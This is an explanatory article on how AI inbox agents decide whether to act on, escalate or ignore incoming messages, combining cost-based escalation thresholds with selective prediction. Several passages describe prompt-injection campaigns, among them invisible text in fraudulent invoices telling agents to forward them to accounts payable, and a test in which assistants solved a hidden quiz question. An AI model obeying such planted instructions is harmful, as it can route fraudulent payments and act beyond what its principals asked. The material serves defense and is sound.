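# How autonomous agents should decide which incoming requests are safe to handle alone

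## What the agent decides and who writes its messages

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that reads text and uses tools to take actions, such as sending an email, changing a record or paying an invoice. Companies and private users now connect these agents to inboxes, support queues and chat channels, so anyone who knows the address can send them text. The agent has to decide whether to handle each message alone, pass it to a person, or leave it. This sorting is called triage. Some messages come from people who want the agent to sort them wrongly.

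Inbox agents already do much without supervision. *Agentic Email* (2026), an essay on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, describes agents that read all of a user's mail, choose what to ignore, draft some replies for approval, send others on their own, and arrange or decline meetings. Companies may let agents do more. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, lists forwarding mail, creating tickets, updating records and using tools connected to finance and payment systems. According to Sublime Security's *How Sublime's AI agents are secure by design*, OpenClaw, a software framework for running agents, gained millions of users within a year while granting broad permissions over email, files and the command line. Sublime sells email security, so it has an interest in emphasizing the danger, but other writers describe similar access.

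Some owners tightly restrict what their agent can do. *Agentic Email* mentions one who gives the agent read-only access to mail and no internet connection, and has it write proposed replies into a plain text file for a person to check. The agent never has to judge which requests are safe to handle alone, because it can't act on any of them without a person. This also makes it much less useful, so many people give their agents more freedom and accept the problem of triage.

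### Acting, escalating and ignoring

Suppose a small company uses an agent to manage its supplier inbox. The agent can search the purchase records, reply to emails, edit supplier records and forward messages to staff. Three messages arrive. A cardboard box supplier asks whether an order was for 40 cartons or 400. A label supplier says it has changed banks and gives a new account for future invoices. A firm the company has never dealt with advertises a discount on warehouse shelving.

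The agent can act on the order query. It looks up the order and replies that the number was 400, and nobody at the company needs to read the exchange. It should escalate the change of bank details, which means handing the decision to a human reviewer. The reviewer here is the bookkeeper, who can ring the supplier on a number the company already holds. The old account stays in the record until the bookkeeper decides. Escalating takes some minutes of the bookkeeper's time and may delay the supplier's payment. The agent ignores the advertisement, which means it takes no action and tells nobody.

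Refusing, quarantining and escalating a message can look like ignoring it, but they have different effects. The agent acts when it writes back to refuse an offer or a request. An honest supplier learns from the refusal that the company does not accept new bank details by email, but a fraudster learns that the mailbox is live and that this attempt failed. The agent also acts when it quarantines a message, moving it somewhere staff will not open it by accident and keeping it for inspection. An ignored message stays in the inbox, where the next person to read it may fall for it. Escalating leaves the request undecided, and the reviewer may still grant it.

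The difference matters most when the agent ignores a message it shouldn't. IRONSCALES, another email-security company, describes a demand for $74,250 sent to an accounts-payable address at a healthcare services organisation. The attacker had taken over the mailbox of a real small business, so the email passed the standard check on whether a server may send mail for a given domain. The body contained a fabricated conversation. Automated triage picked up the discount language and payment terms and classified the email, with high confidence, as promotional bulk mail. A human analyst relabelled it as payment fraud and quarantined the affected mailbox. IRONSCALES chose the case, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that ignoring a message has its own risks. If the supplier agent had mistaken such an email for another shelving advertisement, it would have made no payment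 but would also have failed to warn anyone about the fraud.

### Who can give the agent instructions

An agent's principals are the people or organisations whose instructions it should follow. In the example, they are the company and those who speak for it, the owner and the bookkeeper. Everyone else who writes to the inbox is a non-principal. The box supplier may have dealt honestly with the company for twenty years and still have no authority to direct its agent. When the supplier asks about an order, the agent answers because the owner told it to answer suppliers' questions about orders.

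A non-principal can still report facts, and an agent that ignored them would be useless. The label supplier's email is evidence that somebody with access to a mailbox wants the money sent to a different account. That person may be a clerk at the supplier or a thief, and the agent can weigh the evidence for each. But nothing in the email can authorise the change. If the sender claims that the owner has already approved it, that is another factual claim, which the agent can check with the owner.

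Sublime Security's *AI safety evolved* describes a strict form of this rule for the company's own agents, which analyse suspicious mail. Their prompts keep an email's content apart from the agent's instructions, and direct the model to treat anything in the email as evidence to analyse and never as a command to follow. These agents have read-only tools, so they lose little by following the rule. A supplier agent needs a looser version, because honest suppliers routinely ask for things such as another copy of a purchase order or a different delivery slot. One workable version lets an outsider's request select among the actions the principals have already allowed, but not add to them. The agent could then send a supplier its own purchase order, but would need a principal's confirmation before changing where the money goes.

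### Ability, legitimacy and stakes

Whether the agent should handle a request alone depends on whether it can do the task correctly, whether the request is legitimate, and how bad a mistake would be. People easily confuse these questions. Changing a supplier's bank account number is easy, because the agent only has to copy digits from an email into a form. But the email could come from a fraudster, and the next invoice could be large. Now suppose the box supplier disputes a delivery that came in three part-shipments with two credit notes. The request is legitimate and a wrong first answer would require little more than an apology, but the agent may well get the sums wrong.

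In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) describes a task done well that nobody had properly asked for. Howard prepared two versions of a five-question algebra quiz that looked the same on the page, but one also contained a sixth problem, invisible to a human reader but available to software that extracts the file's text. Howard asked two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, for complete worked answer sheets. Both did the mathematics correctly, and both solved the hidden problem too, although they had noticed something odd about the document.

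A teacher who looked at the page would have seen five questions and could not have meant to assign a sixth, so the extra work came from the document. The assistants have a defense, since the request was for complete answers and the sixth question was in the file. The test was small and harmless, but it is relevant to triage because a check on the quality of the answers would have found nothing wrong.

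Ability and legitimacy can be put into one probability. Acting is right only if the request is legitimate and the agent also carries it out correctly:

P(acting is right) = P(legitimate) × P(correct, given legitimate)

Suppose that one in fifty emails about new bank details is fraudulent, and that the agent edits the record correctly 99% of the time. The probability that the email is genuine and the edit is correct is 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.97. Flawless editing would raise it only to 0.98, because the remaining risk is that a fraudster wrote the email. A model's 99% confidence may cover only the editing. The harm from each kind of error doesn't change the combined probability, but it determines how high that probability must be before the agent should act without a person. A 3% chance of error is tolerable in a reply about cartons but too high for a payment of tens of thousands of dollars.

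### Deception and prompt injection

Hostile senders have two ways to get a bad request through. They can deceive the agent with false facts that would also fool a person, or they can use prompt injection, which is text written to make an AI system follow the author's instructions instead of its principals'.

Deception is much the older of the two, and the label supplier's email resembles a very common fraud. Dynamic Business reports in *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox* that Australia's cyber security agency counts business email compromise among the most common threats to small businesses. Criminals take over or imitate the mailbox of a supplier or an executive, then redirect payments or change banking details. Small firms are frequent targets because they often approve payments and account changes based on trust and an email, without verifying the request independently.

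Microsoft (2026) analysed a campaign of over a million emails whose senders posed as chief executives and pressed the executives' accounts-payable departments to pay nearly $50,000. The emails included a fabricated invoice and an invented exchange between the executive and the software company ServiceNow. Smalley (2026) reports in *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* that Microsoft's researchers found the campaign in early August and that about 88% of the targets were American. Microsoft also saw signs that the senders had used generative AI to write the templates, but the scam did not depend on an AI system reading the emails.

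Prompt injection requires an attacker. Security writers usually call it indirect when it arrives by email, because the instructions are in material the system reads rather than in what its user types. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, uses the term this way and reports that criminals are developing tools for such attacks. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* uses the terms differently, with "direct" injection trying to make an agent do something, such as forward or delete mail, and "indirect" injection trying to change an AI filter's verdict from malicious to benign. Sublime's distinction is useful for triage because a sender can try to misuse the agent's tools or mislead its sorting of messages.

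Deception and injection call for different defences. An agent that never obeyed a stranger's instructions could still accept a well-forged invoice. Phoning the supplier would expose the forgery, but it would come too late if the agent had already carried out an injected instruction. The two kinds of attack are not always distinct. *Agentic Email* reproduces an example by the programmer Simon Willison, in which a friendly note falsely tells an assistant that its owner wants password-reset emails sent elsewhere. The note is an injection, but it might also fool a new human secretary. Hidden text is not always a sign of injection, either. Microsoft (2026) found a phishing campaign that used invisible characters only to break up words such as "funding", so that email filters would not recognise them.

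On 22 October 2026, Sublime Security observed a campaign whose emails combined deception with prompt injection. Sublime published its report, *Invoice fraud campaign adds prompt injection aimed at email AI agents*, four days later, and Trent gives a detailed account of it. The visible part of the emails was conventional invoice fraud. The senders impersonated a North American cybersecurity company, attached invoices for around $88,000, and posed as founders or chief executives of the target organisation. They offered a 10% discount that was about to expire and fabricated earlier replies to suggest a conversation in progress. The recipients were mostly financial controllers.

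The emails also contained an instruction in characters that mail programs do not display. In it, the attacker told any AI agent reading the inbox to forward the email, with its invoice, to what looked like an accounts-payable address at the target's own company. The attacker did not ask the agent to pay anything or reveal any data. As Trent points out, forwarding alone could put the invoice in a payment queue, trigger automated processing, or bring it to an employee who expects to receive invoices. A company might well let its agent forward invoices to accounts payable alone. The task is easy, and it looks harmless if one ignores the payment that may follow.

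Sublime tried the emails on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised the injection and advised the user to report it. The tests did not measure how often agents would have forwarded the invoice. Trent names no victims or losses and describes such attacks as still experimental.

Even so, the evidence of attacks grew over the year. In February *Agentic Email* reported hearing of no major security failures from email agents, and in May Sublime Security still regarded injection against mailbox agents as mostly proof of concept. By October there were real campaigns. Besides Sublime's case, the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants, according to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026). The part meant to deceive people was hardly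 new. By June IRONSCALES had described a very similar lure: a demand for nearly $90,000 in the name of the security company Proofpoint, sent to a financial controller, with a forged thread and a 10% discount for paying the same day. Nothing ties it to the October senders, but it shows that the fraud was already circulating without any injection. Adding an invisible line for agents takes a sender very little effort, and the email can still work on a person if the agent ignores that line.

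### Why past messages are a poor guide

Developers usually estimate a system's reliability by running it on past examples. If an agent sorts 1,000 of last month's messages and gets one wrong, they expect about one error in the next 1,000. This assumes that new messages will resemble past ones, which is reasonable for order queries because suppliers don't think about the agent when they write them.

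A hostile author can keep trying different wordings until one fools the agent. Suppose one wording in a thousand causes a mistake. An honest supplier will use it by chance about once in a thousand messages. A fraudster who finds it can use it every time, against every company that runs the same agent, and the error rate on those messages will be close to 100%. The agent has not changed, and the old test was accurate for the messages it contained, but it does not predict the error rate on messages selected to cause mistakes.

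The mix of messages can also change faster than anyone can retest the agent. In February 2026 the number of messages that Microsoft flagged for the invisible-character trick rose from about 21,000 to over 1.3 million in a day. The phishing campaign Microsoft described used the characters to get past email filters, so the jump doesn't measure attacks on agents, but it shows how quickly a rare kind of message can become common. A low error rate on last year's mail is still good evidence about how the supplier agent will handle questions about cartons. It is much weaker evidence about how the agent will handle the next email with new bank details, because the sender may have worded that email to get past it.

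## Setting the thresholds from the costs of each mistake

Even if an email about new bank details is 98% likely to be genuine, whether the agent should act on it alone depends on how much a mistake would cost. Once the company has estimated the cost of each kind of mistake and of the reviewer's time, it can calculate two thresholds. The agent should act when the probability that the message is genuine is above the higher threshold, ignore the message when it is below the lower one, and escalate to the reviewer in between.

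### The two-threshold rule

Let p be the probability that a request is legitimate. Acting on an illegitimate request costs the company A, ignoring a legitimate one costs B, and escalating any request costs E. A correct decision that the agent makes alone costs nothing. To keep the algebra short, assume that the agent carries out every legitimate request correctly, so p is also the probability that acting is right. Assume too that the reviewer never makes a mistake, although real reviewers do.

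The agent doesn't know whether the request is good, so it has to compare average costs:

- acting costs (1 − p) × A
- ignoring costs p × B
- escalating costs E

Acting has a lower expected loss than escalating when (1 − p) × A is less than E, which rearranges to p > 1 − E/A. Ignoring has a lower expected loss than escalating when p × B is less than E, or p < E/B.

Suppose a wrong change of bank details costs the company $2,000 on average, because the next payment goes to a thief and the bank recovers only part of it. Ignoring a genuine change costs $50, for a bounced payment and an apology. The bookkeeper's check costs $5. With A = 2,000, B = 50 and E = 5, the agent should act if the probability that the request is genuine is above 1 − 5/2,000, which is 99.75%, and ignore the request if it is below 5/50, which is 10%.

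The agent therefore sends the email that is 98% likely to be genuine to the bookkeeper, because escalating it would cost $5, while acting on it would cost $40 on average and ignoring it $49. If the probability were 99.9%, acting would cost $2 on average, which is less than the $5 check.

Escalation is worthwhile only if a check costs less than AB/(A + B), which here is 100,000/2,050, or about $48.80. As E rises, the upper threshold falls and the lower one rises, until they meet when E reaches this limit and 1 − E/A equals E/B. At that point p is about 97.6%, and acting and ignoring both cost about $48.80 on average. At every other value of p, one of the two costs less, so a more expensive check is never worthwhile. If checks cost more than the limit, the agent needs only one threshold, A/(A + B), and should act above 97.6% and ignore below it.

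Escalating costs more than the minutes a reviewer spends. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (1999), a paper on when software should notify people about their email, weighs the cost of interrupting someone against the cost of making the message wait. Both costs change during the day. If the bookkeeper is closing the month's accounts and an interruption costs $15, the agent should act above 99.25% and ignore below 30%. If the supplier can wait, the agent could also hold the message until the afternoon.

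The rule also assumes that ignoring a bad message costs nothing, although a colleague may find it later and pay. If an ignored bad message costs C on average, the lower threshold becomes (E − C)/(B − C). If C is $3, the threshold drops from 10% to about 4%. Once C reaches $5, the cost of the check, the agent should never ignore a message about bank details.

### Different thresholds for different actions

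Suppose the label supplier's email also contains a request to move Tuesday's delivery to Wednesday. If the request is false, somebody has to ring the supplier and move the delivery back, which costs $20. Ignoring a genuine request costs $10. The same formulas give an upper threshold of 75% and a lower one of 50%. At a 98% probability that the requests are genuine, the agent should move the delivery itself but send the bank details to the bookkeeper, even though both requests came in the same email.

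Mistakes cost even less when the request is a question about the size of an order. If replying to the wrong person costs $6 and ignoring an honest supplier costs $10, escalation is worthwhile only if it costs less than $3.75. The bookkeeper's time costs $5, so the agent should never escalate such a question.

| Request | A | B | E | Ignore below | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change bank details | $2,000 | $50 | $5 | 10% | 99.75% |
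| Move a delivery | $20 | $10 | $5 | 50% | 75% |
| Confirm an order size | $6 | $10 | $5 | 37.5% | 37.5% |

If a company gave its agent one confidence threshold for everything, the agent would escalate some requests it should handle and handle some it should escalate. With a threshold of 95%, it would escalate a delivery request at 90% confidence, spending $5 to avoid an average loss of $2. It would also act on a change of bank details at 96% confidence, risking an average loss of $80 to save $5. *Removable Defects* (Qian, 2026), a theoretical paper on narrow agents that escalate what they can't handle, calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant". On this view, it is a design error to build an escalation threshold that nobody can adjust as the stakes change.

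### Where the rule comes from

The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best way for a pattern-recognition system to decline to classify some of its inputs. Researchers call this "rejecting" an input, which for an agent means escalating a message, not refusing it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the version that assigns one penalty to a wrong answer and another to abstaining. Under that version, the system should abstain when its expected loss from answering exceeds the penalty for abstaining. *Learning with Rejection* gives two examples of what the abstention penalty can represent, a further medical test and the transfer of a caller from an automated phone system to a human representative.

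*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states Chow's rule for two classes. Both kinds of error cost 1 and abstaining costs c. The system answers "yes" when the probability of yes is above 1 − c, answers "no" when it is below c, and otherwise abstains. This is the two-threshold rule with A = B = 1 and E = c. If c is 0.2, the thresholds are 80% and 20%, and they meet when c reaches 0.5. The paper also points out that the system doesn't need the exact probability, only where it falls relative to the thresholds.

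Chow also showed how to calculate an optimal system's error rate from how often it rejects at each threshold. Suppose that 1,000 messages have probabilities of being safe between 99% and 99.5%. Between five and ten of them should be bad, so an owner who lowers the upper threshold from 99.5% to 99% should expect five to ten more wrong actions. This estimate requires no labeled messages, but the probabilities must be accurate. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that exact probabilities are impossible to get in practice. It describes an alternative that uses the system's ROC curve, a plot of how many good and bad cases it accepts at each possible cut-off, to pick the two cut-offs with the lowest total cost. This method did better than Chow's rule on real data in earlier studies that the paper cites.

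For language-model agents, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) use a single threshold in *Act or Escalate?*, because their agent either carries out its own decision or escalates it. Their threshold is one minus the ratio of the escalation cost to the error cost, the same as 1 − E/A. They prove that this threshold has a lower expected cost than any other when the agent's probabilities are accurate, and that a consistent bias in the probabilities raises the cost. For the bank details, even a small bias matters. An agent that overrates every request by one percentage point acts when the true probability is above 98.75%. It would accept an email whose true probability is 98.8%, at an average cost of $24, when a check costs $5.

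*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes the closest ancestor of an inbox agent, LookOut, which worked inside Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something, using a text classifier that Horvitz's team had first trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. It then did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead and opened the calendar with a draft appointment filled in.

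Horvitz derived the thresholds by plotting the average value of each option against the probability as a straight line. The best option at any probability is the one with the highest line. Asking is usually better than an unwanted action but worse than a wanted one, so its line is often the highest in the middle of the graph, and the thresholds are the two points where it crosses the other lines. Horvitz let the value of asking depend on whether the user wanted the service. A supplier agent may need to do the same, since escalating an honest request delays the supplier. If escalation costs $8 for good requests and $5 for bad ones, the agent should act on bank details above 99.6% instead of 99.75%.

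Horvitz expected the thresholds to change with circumstances. An unwanted calendar window annoys a user who is concentrating on something else, so LookOut would need a higher probability before acting. A rushed user loses more when the program fails to help, which lowers the threshold. When LookOut was unsure, it could also do less, which in the rule means choosing an action with a smaller A. If it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, for example, it showed the whole week and left the rest to the user.

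LookOut had an easier job than the supplier agent in one respect. It had to guess what its own user wanted, and the senders had no reason to mislead it. Its worst mistake was an unwanted appointment that the user could decline to save.

Three-way decision theory reaches the same rule from a different starting point. *A Theory of Three-way Decisions*, an overview of the computer scientist Yao's work, traces the theory to rough sets, a mathematical way of describing categories when the available information may not settle what belongs in them. Yao's approach is to accept items that clearly belong, reject those that clearly don't, and put off a decision on the boundary cases. *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)* interprets the two thresholds as the tolerable levels of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection. For the bank details, these are E/A, or 0.25%, and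 E/B, or 10%.

Zhou, Yao and Luo (2010) applied this to spam. They assigned a cost to each choice, calculated two thresholds on the odds that an email was legitimate, and set undecided emails aside until more information was available. As odds, the bank-detail thresholds are 399 to 1 and 1 to 9. In *Cost-sensitive three-way email spam filtering*, Zhou, Yao and Luo (2014) gave users a third folder for suspected spam and reported that their filter sent fewer legitimate emails to the spam folder. Any third folder would bring part of that improvement, because the filter no longer has to decide the hardest cases. The user has to read those emails instead, so filters should be compared on total cost, which their method is designed to minimise. An agent that can change payment records does the most damage by accepting a bad email, rather than by hiding a good one as a spam filter does.

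### When nobody can state the costs

Unlike the company in the example, real companies seldom know their costs to the dollar. They can't say exactly how much it costs to annoy a supplier, and the loss from fraud varies from one invoice to the next. Liu, Yao and Li call estimating the loss functions "a main difficulty" in applying the theory of three-way decisions.

The thresholds depend only on the ratios E/A and E/B, so the owner doesn't have to estimate the cost of a fraud. The owner only has to decide how many honest changes of bank details the bookkeeper should check to prevent one fraudulent one. If the answer is 400, the threshold is 1 − 1/400, or 99.75% again.

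Rough figures are often good enough, because the exact value of A matters only for messages close to the threshold. At p = 98%, acting beats escalating only if a wrong change costs less than E/(1 − p), which is 5/0.02, or $250. An owner who can't tell whether a fraud would cost $1,000 or $10,000 still knows that the agent should escalate, because both figures are above $250.

LookOut's users could set the two thresholds themselves instead of stating costs. Horvitz notes that thresholds chosen directly still imply costs. An owner can therefore check a threshold by calculating the cost it implies. If escalating costs $5, an upper threshold of 95% makes sense only if a wrong action costs 5/0.05, or $100. An owner who would accept that threshold for bank details but regularly pays invoices of several thousand dollars probably chose it just because it sounded cautious.

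A company can also set the thresholds by how many messages its reviewer can check. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes a method by Pietraszek that minimises the cost of errors while keeping the share of cases the classifier abstains on under a fixed limit. A bookkeeper may not know what an escalation costs but know that nobody can properly check more than 20 a day. The company can then raise E in the formulas until the agent escalates about 20 messages a day. It still has to judge roughly how bad the different errors are, and this approach works poorly on a day when 60 messages need checking.

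### Rare catastrophic losses

An average can hide a rare but very large loss. Suppose that 999 in 1,000 wrong changes of bank details cost $500 each and the other costs $1.5 million, because it diverts the payment for a new factory. The average is still about $2,000, so the rule gives the same threshold as before. A large corporation could reasonably accept that threshold, but the $1.5 million loss might bankrupt a small company, which could not then make up the loss on later messages.

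The company may also misjudge the average loss. A hundred past frauds would probably not include the $1.5 million one, so the company would estimate the average at $500. The agent would then act above 99%, where acting really costs up to $20 on average. Even a careful company can make this mistake, because it will have few past disasters to learn from.

In Qian's model, which is built for losses of this kind, the average loss per task is the share of tasks that are dangerous, times the agent's miss rate (the share of dangerous tasks on which it acts anyway), times the size of the loss. If one task in 1,000 is dangerous and the agent misses 1% of those, a loss of $100,000 costs $1 per task on average. A loss of $10 million costs $100 per task, probably far more than the agent saves. The miss rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.01% to bring that back to $1. In general, the miss rate must fall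 in proportion as the loss grows, unless the company caps the loss, for instance by limiting what the agent can spend.

Qian also considers an owner whose wealth compounds, as invested money does. A total loss leaves nothing to compound, so if the agent runs any fixed risk of ruin each period, the expected growth rate is minus infinity, however much the agent earns in the meantime. An owner who cares about long-run growth should therefore not accept any risk of ruin to save bookkeeping.

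According to Qian, the evidence required grows only with the logarithm of the loss. Cutting the miss rate a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, takes only about twice as much evidence. But this depends on each new piece of evidence being independent of the others. An agent learns little from rereading the same email, but a phone call to the supplier can settle the matter.

No threshold helps if the agent can't tell good requests from bad ones. If a thief takes over the label supplier's mailbox and copies the wording of an earlier, genuine email, an agent that looks only at the text and the address will treat the two emails alike. Qian proves that such an agent acts on the bad requests exactly as often as on the good ones, so if it accepts 90% of the honest changes, it also accepts 90% of the thefts. Once the possible loss is large enough, the best it can do with these emails is to escalate all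 of them. In the example that point is $250, the break-even figure for a message that is 98% likely to be genuine.

The usual safeguard is a fixed list of actions that always need a person. In the formula, this means setting A so high that no probability is enough. Such a list costs little when the action is rare. If suppliers change their bank details 20 times a year, checking every change costs $100. Acting alone on a genuine change saves at most the $5 check, so one $2,000 fraud cancels the savings from 400 correct decisions. For bank details, a list is better than a threshold unless the agent's probabilities are extremely reliable.

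A list can instead name what the agent may do, and the agent escalates everything else. Qian describes a protocol called Agent World in which each agent publishes a closed list of the kinds of task it accepts. The agent can also declare whether it will pass other work to its owner, offer it to other agents on a market, or decline it. A danger nobody thought of then leads to escalation by default. Agent World is a design, and Qian reports no data from its use.

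The remaining risk is a dangerous request in a category that the company has declared safe, such as the forwarding requested in the October invoice campaign. Errors can also cluster. If the agent wrongly accepts one email, it may accept 50 copies the same day, and a rule applied to each message separately would treat one large risk as 50 small ones. Qian's model doesn't cover such clusters. A daily cap on the total value of the agent's actions would limit the damage, even if nobody had foreseen the particular email.

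### Harm to people outside the company

An agent's mistakes can hurt people who had no part in setting its thresholds, but the costs considered so far all fall on the company. Horvitz similarly measures an action's value by its value to the user, and in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's model, the person who delegated the task bears the costs of both errors and escalations.

Suppose someone claiming to work for a haulage firm asks for the home address of a driver who made a delivery last week. If the claim is false, sending the address may cost the company no more than $20 in embarrassment. With A at $20 and E at $5, the agent should send the address whenever p is above 75%. But the person asking could be a violent former partner of the driver. If the company also counted an average harm to the driver of $5,000, A would rise to $5,020 and the threshold to 99.9%.

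The formula works whoever bears the harm, so the simplest remedy is to include that harm in A. But the company chooses the figure and saves money by choosing a low one. Legal liability corrects this only to the extent that victims can find out what happened and make the company pay. The driver might also reject the whole comparison, having never agreed that an address may go to a stranger whenever the expected harm is less than five dollars of a bookkeeper's time. A company that accepts this objection can add the disclosure of personal details to the list of actions that always need a person. That person should then ask the driver, since a reviewer who works for the company may make the same trade-off as the agent.

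## Acting only where the error can be bounded

The cost rule works only if the agent's probabilities are accurate, and a language model's often aren't. Nothing guarantees that the emails it marks as 99.75% likely to be genuine turn out genuine 399 times in 400. Selective prediction needs only a score that tends to rank safe messages above unsafe ones. The owner measures how often the agent errs on messages scoring above each possible cut-off, then lets it decide alone on those above a cut-off where the error rate is low enough.

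### Coverage and selective risk

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe such a system as a pair of functions. The predictor f gives an answer for every message x. The selection function g equals 1 if the system should use that answer and 0 if it should abstain, which for an inbox agent means escalating. Two quantities describe how well the pair works:

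coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[loss(f(x), y) × g(x)] / E[g(x)]

Here y is the correct answer, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and E is the average over all messages. Coverage is the share of messages that the agent decides without a person, and selective risk is the error rate among those messages. If the agent receives 1,000 messages, decides 800 alone and gets 8 of them wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 1%, regardless of how many of the other 200 it would have gotten wrong.

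A lower cut-off raises coverage and usually raises risk too. El-Yaniv and Wiener call this the risk-coverage trade-off. Plotting risk against coverage gives a curve, and the area under it is a common summary measure. If the score is good, risk falls quickly as the agent reduces coverage, whereas a useless score makes the agent escalate at random and leaves the error rate on the remaining messages unchanged.

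*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) measured the trade-off between abstentions and errors in image classifiers. One network misclassified about 6.5% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. When the network abstained on the 4% of pictures it was least sure about, its error rate on the rest was 4.9%. When it abstained on 21%, the error rate fell to 0.9%.

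Selective risk is an average, so it can hide a dangerous group of messages. The 8 errors among 800 messages could all be among 20 changes of bank details, an error rate of 40% for those changes. The owner therefore has to measure each kind of action separately and set a target for each. The cost rule suggests a target of 0.25% for bank details. Even then, some accepted messages will be riskier than the average.

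### Where the score comes from

The score doesn't have to be a probability. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, point out that good calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for selective prediction. Suppose an agent gives every good message a score of 60% and every bad one 55%. Its probabilities are badly wrong, but a cut-off between the two scores separates the messages perfectly. An agent that gives every message 98% in an inbox where 98% are good is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help find the other 2%.

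Token probabilities provide a score without extra computation. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a probability as it goes. The score can be the probability of the whole answer or of its least likely token. Some commercial services don't reveal these probabilities. A low score may also reflect uncertainty about an answer's wording rather than its content. For example, "You ordered 400" and "The order was for 400 cartons" can give the same answer, but the model divides the probability between them.

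Generating several answers and checking whether they agree avoids this problem. Self-consistency counts how often the same final answer comes up. Semantic entropy groups answers that mean the same thing and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared scores for deciding which answers to withhold, using three models and three sets of factual questions. They withheld the same share of answers with each score. With token probabilities, 59% of the withheld answers were wrong, so about two in five abstentions were unnecessary. With semantic entropy, 85% were wrong.

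The advantage isn't universal. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) tested whether various scores could predict which mathematics problems a small open model would solve. On a measure where 1 is perfect, the lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76, while self-consistency and semantic entropy, each using five answers, scored 0.78 and 0.75. Five times the computation therefore improved the result by at most 0.02.

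Agreement across repeated readings is also unreliable when the model makes the same mistake every time. If an invoice is forged well enough that the agent accepts it once, the agent will probably accept it on the next nine readings too.

A model can also output a numerical estimate of its confidence. This takes only a few extra tokens and works with any model, but the estimate is often too high. Luo and colleagues note that models often become overconfident after reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers, because the reward is the same for confident and hesitant errors. Yang and colleagues found that prompting alone did not produce reliable self-assessments in the models they tested. On the mathematics problems, no training-free method that looked only at the question scored above 0.57. In an inbox agent, the sender's text can also influence the estimate.

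A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity, rather than what it writes, to predict whether its answer is correct. It adds little computation to each answer, but the owner needs labelled examples to train it and access to the inside of the model, which most companies that rent a model don't have. Zhang and colleagues found that further training for accuracy often weakened a model's own confidence signals, but that refitting the probe on the updated model largely preserved its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. An owner who changes models should therefore expect to redo both the probe and the cut-off.

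A second model can act as a critic. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) describes a method in which one model breaks the case for its answer into three to five claims, and another questions whichever claim looks weakest. The system keeps the answer only if the second model accepts it and the first never changed it under questioning. On graduate-level science questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 answering and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 checking, the system kept 77% of the answers. Of those, 84% were right, about 30 percentage points more than among the rest. The method took roughly three model calls per question, against eight for the version of self-consistency it was compared with. GPT-5.4 paired with a smaller model from the same family kept only 43% of the answers, but 98% of those were right.

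On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of questions, the signal from weaker pairings disappeared or reversed, so accepted answers could be less accurate than rejected ones. The critic can help only when it has some relevant information, and neither model in such a pair has any about whether the label supplier has changed banks.

That limit applies to the other scores too. Researchers tested them on questions with known answers, where the uncertainty was about whether the model could answer correctly. The scores can indicate that the supplier agent may have added up the credit notes wrongly. They are less informative about whether a request is legitimate, because an agent can read a fraudulent email perfectly, give the same answer ten times, and have no internal sign of error.

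### Choosing a cut-off with a guarantee

Once the agent has a score, the owner needs a cut-off. If the owner tries several on past messages and keeps the one with the best record, that record may be due to luck, and the risk grows with the number of cut-offs tried. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) addresses this by requiring each cut-off to pass with a margin for chance.

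The owner first collects a calibration set of past messages that played no part in building the agent. The agent handles each message, and the owner records the score and whether the agent was right. For each cut-off on a list made beforehand, the owner counts the messages the agent would have accepted and the errors among them. The owner uses these counts to calculate an upper confidence bound, a figure that the true error rate probably doesn't exceed. The owner then chooses the loosest cut-off whose bound is within the target. If no cut-off qualifies, this agent and this score can't meet the target on the available evidence.

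Dong and Shinnou give two ways to calculate the bound. Let γ be the accepted chance that the bound is too low. The simpler one, based on Hoeffding's inequality, is

k/n + √(ln(1/γ) / 2n)

The Clopper–Pearson bound is exact. It is the error rate b at which k or fewer errors in n messages would occur with probability γ, so it solves

Σ (n choose j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = γ, summing over j from 0 to k

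To allow for trying several cut-offs, the owner decides on a total chance of failure, δ, and divides it equally among them.

Suppose the owner of the supplier agent wants at most 2% errors in replies to order queries and accepts a 5% chance that the guarantee fails. There are three cut-offs to test, so γ is 5%/3, or about 1.7%. A calibration set of 1,000 past queries gives these results, with Clopper–Pearson bounds:

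| Cut-off | Accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.4% |
| Medium | 600 | 4 | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Loose | 900 | 12 | 1.3% | 2.4% |

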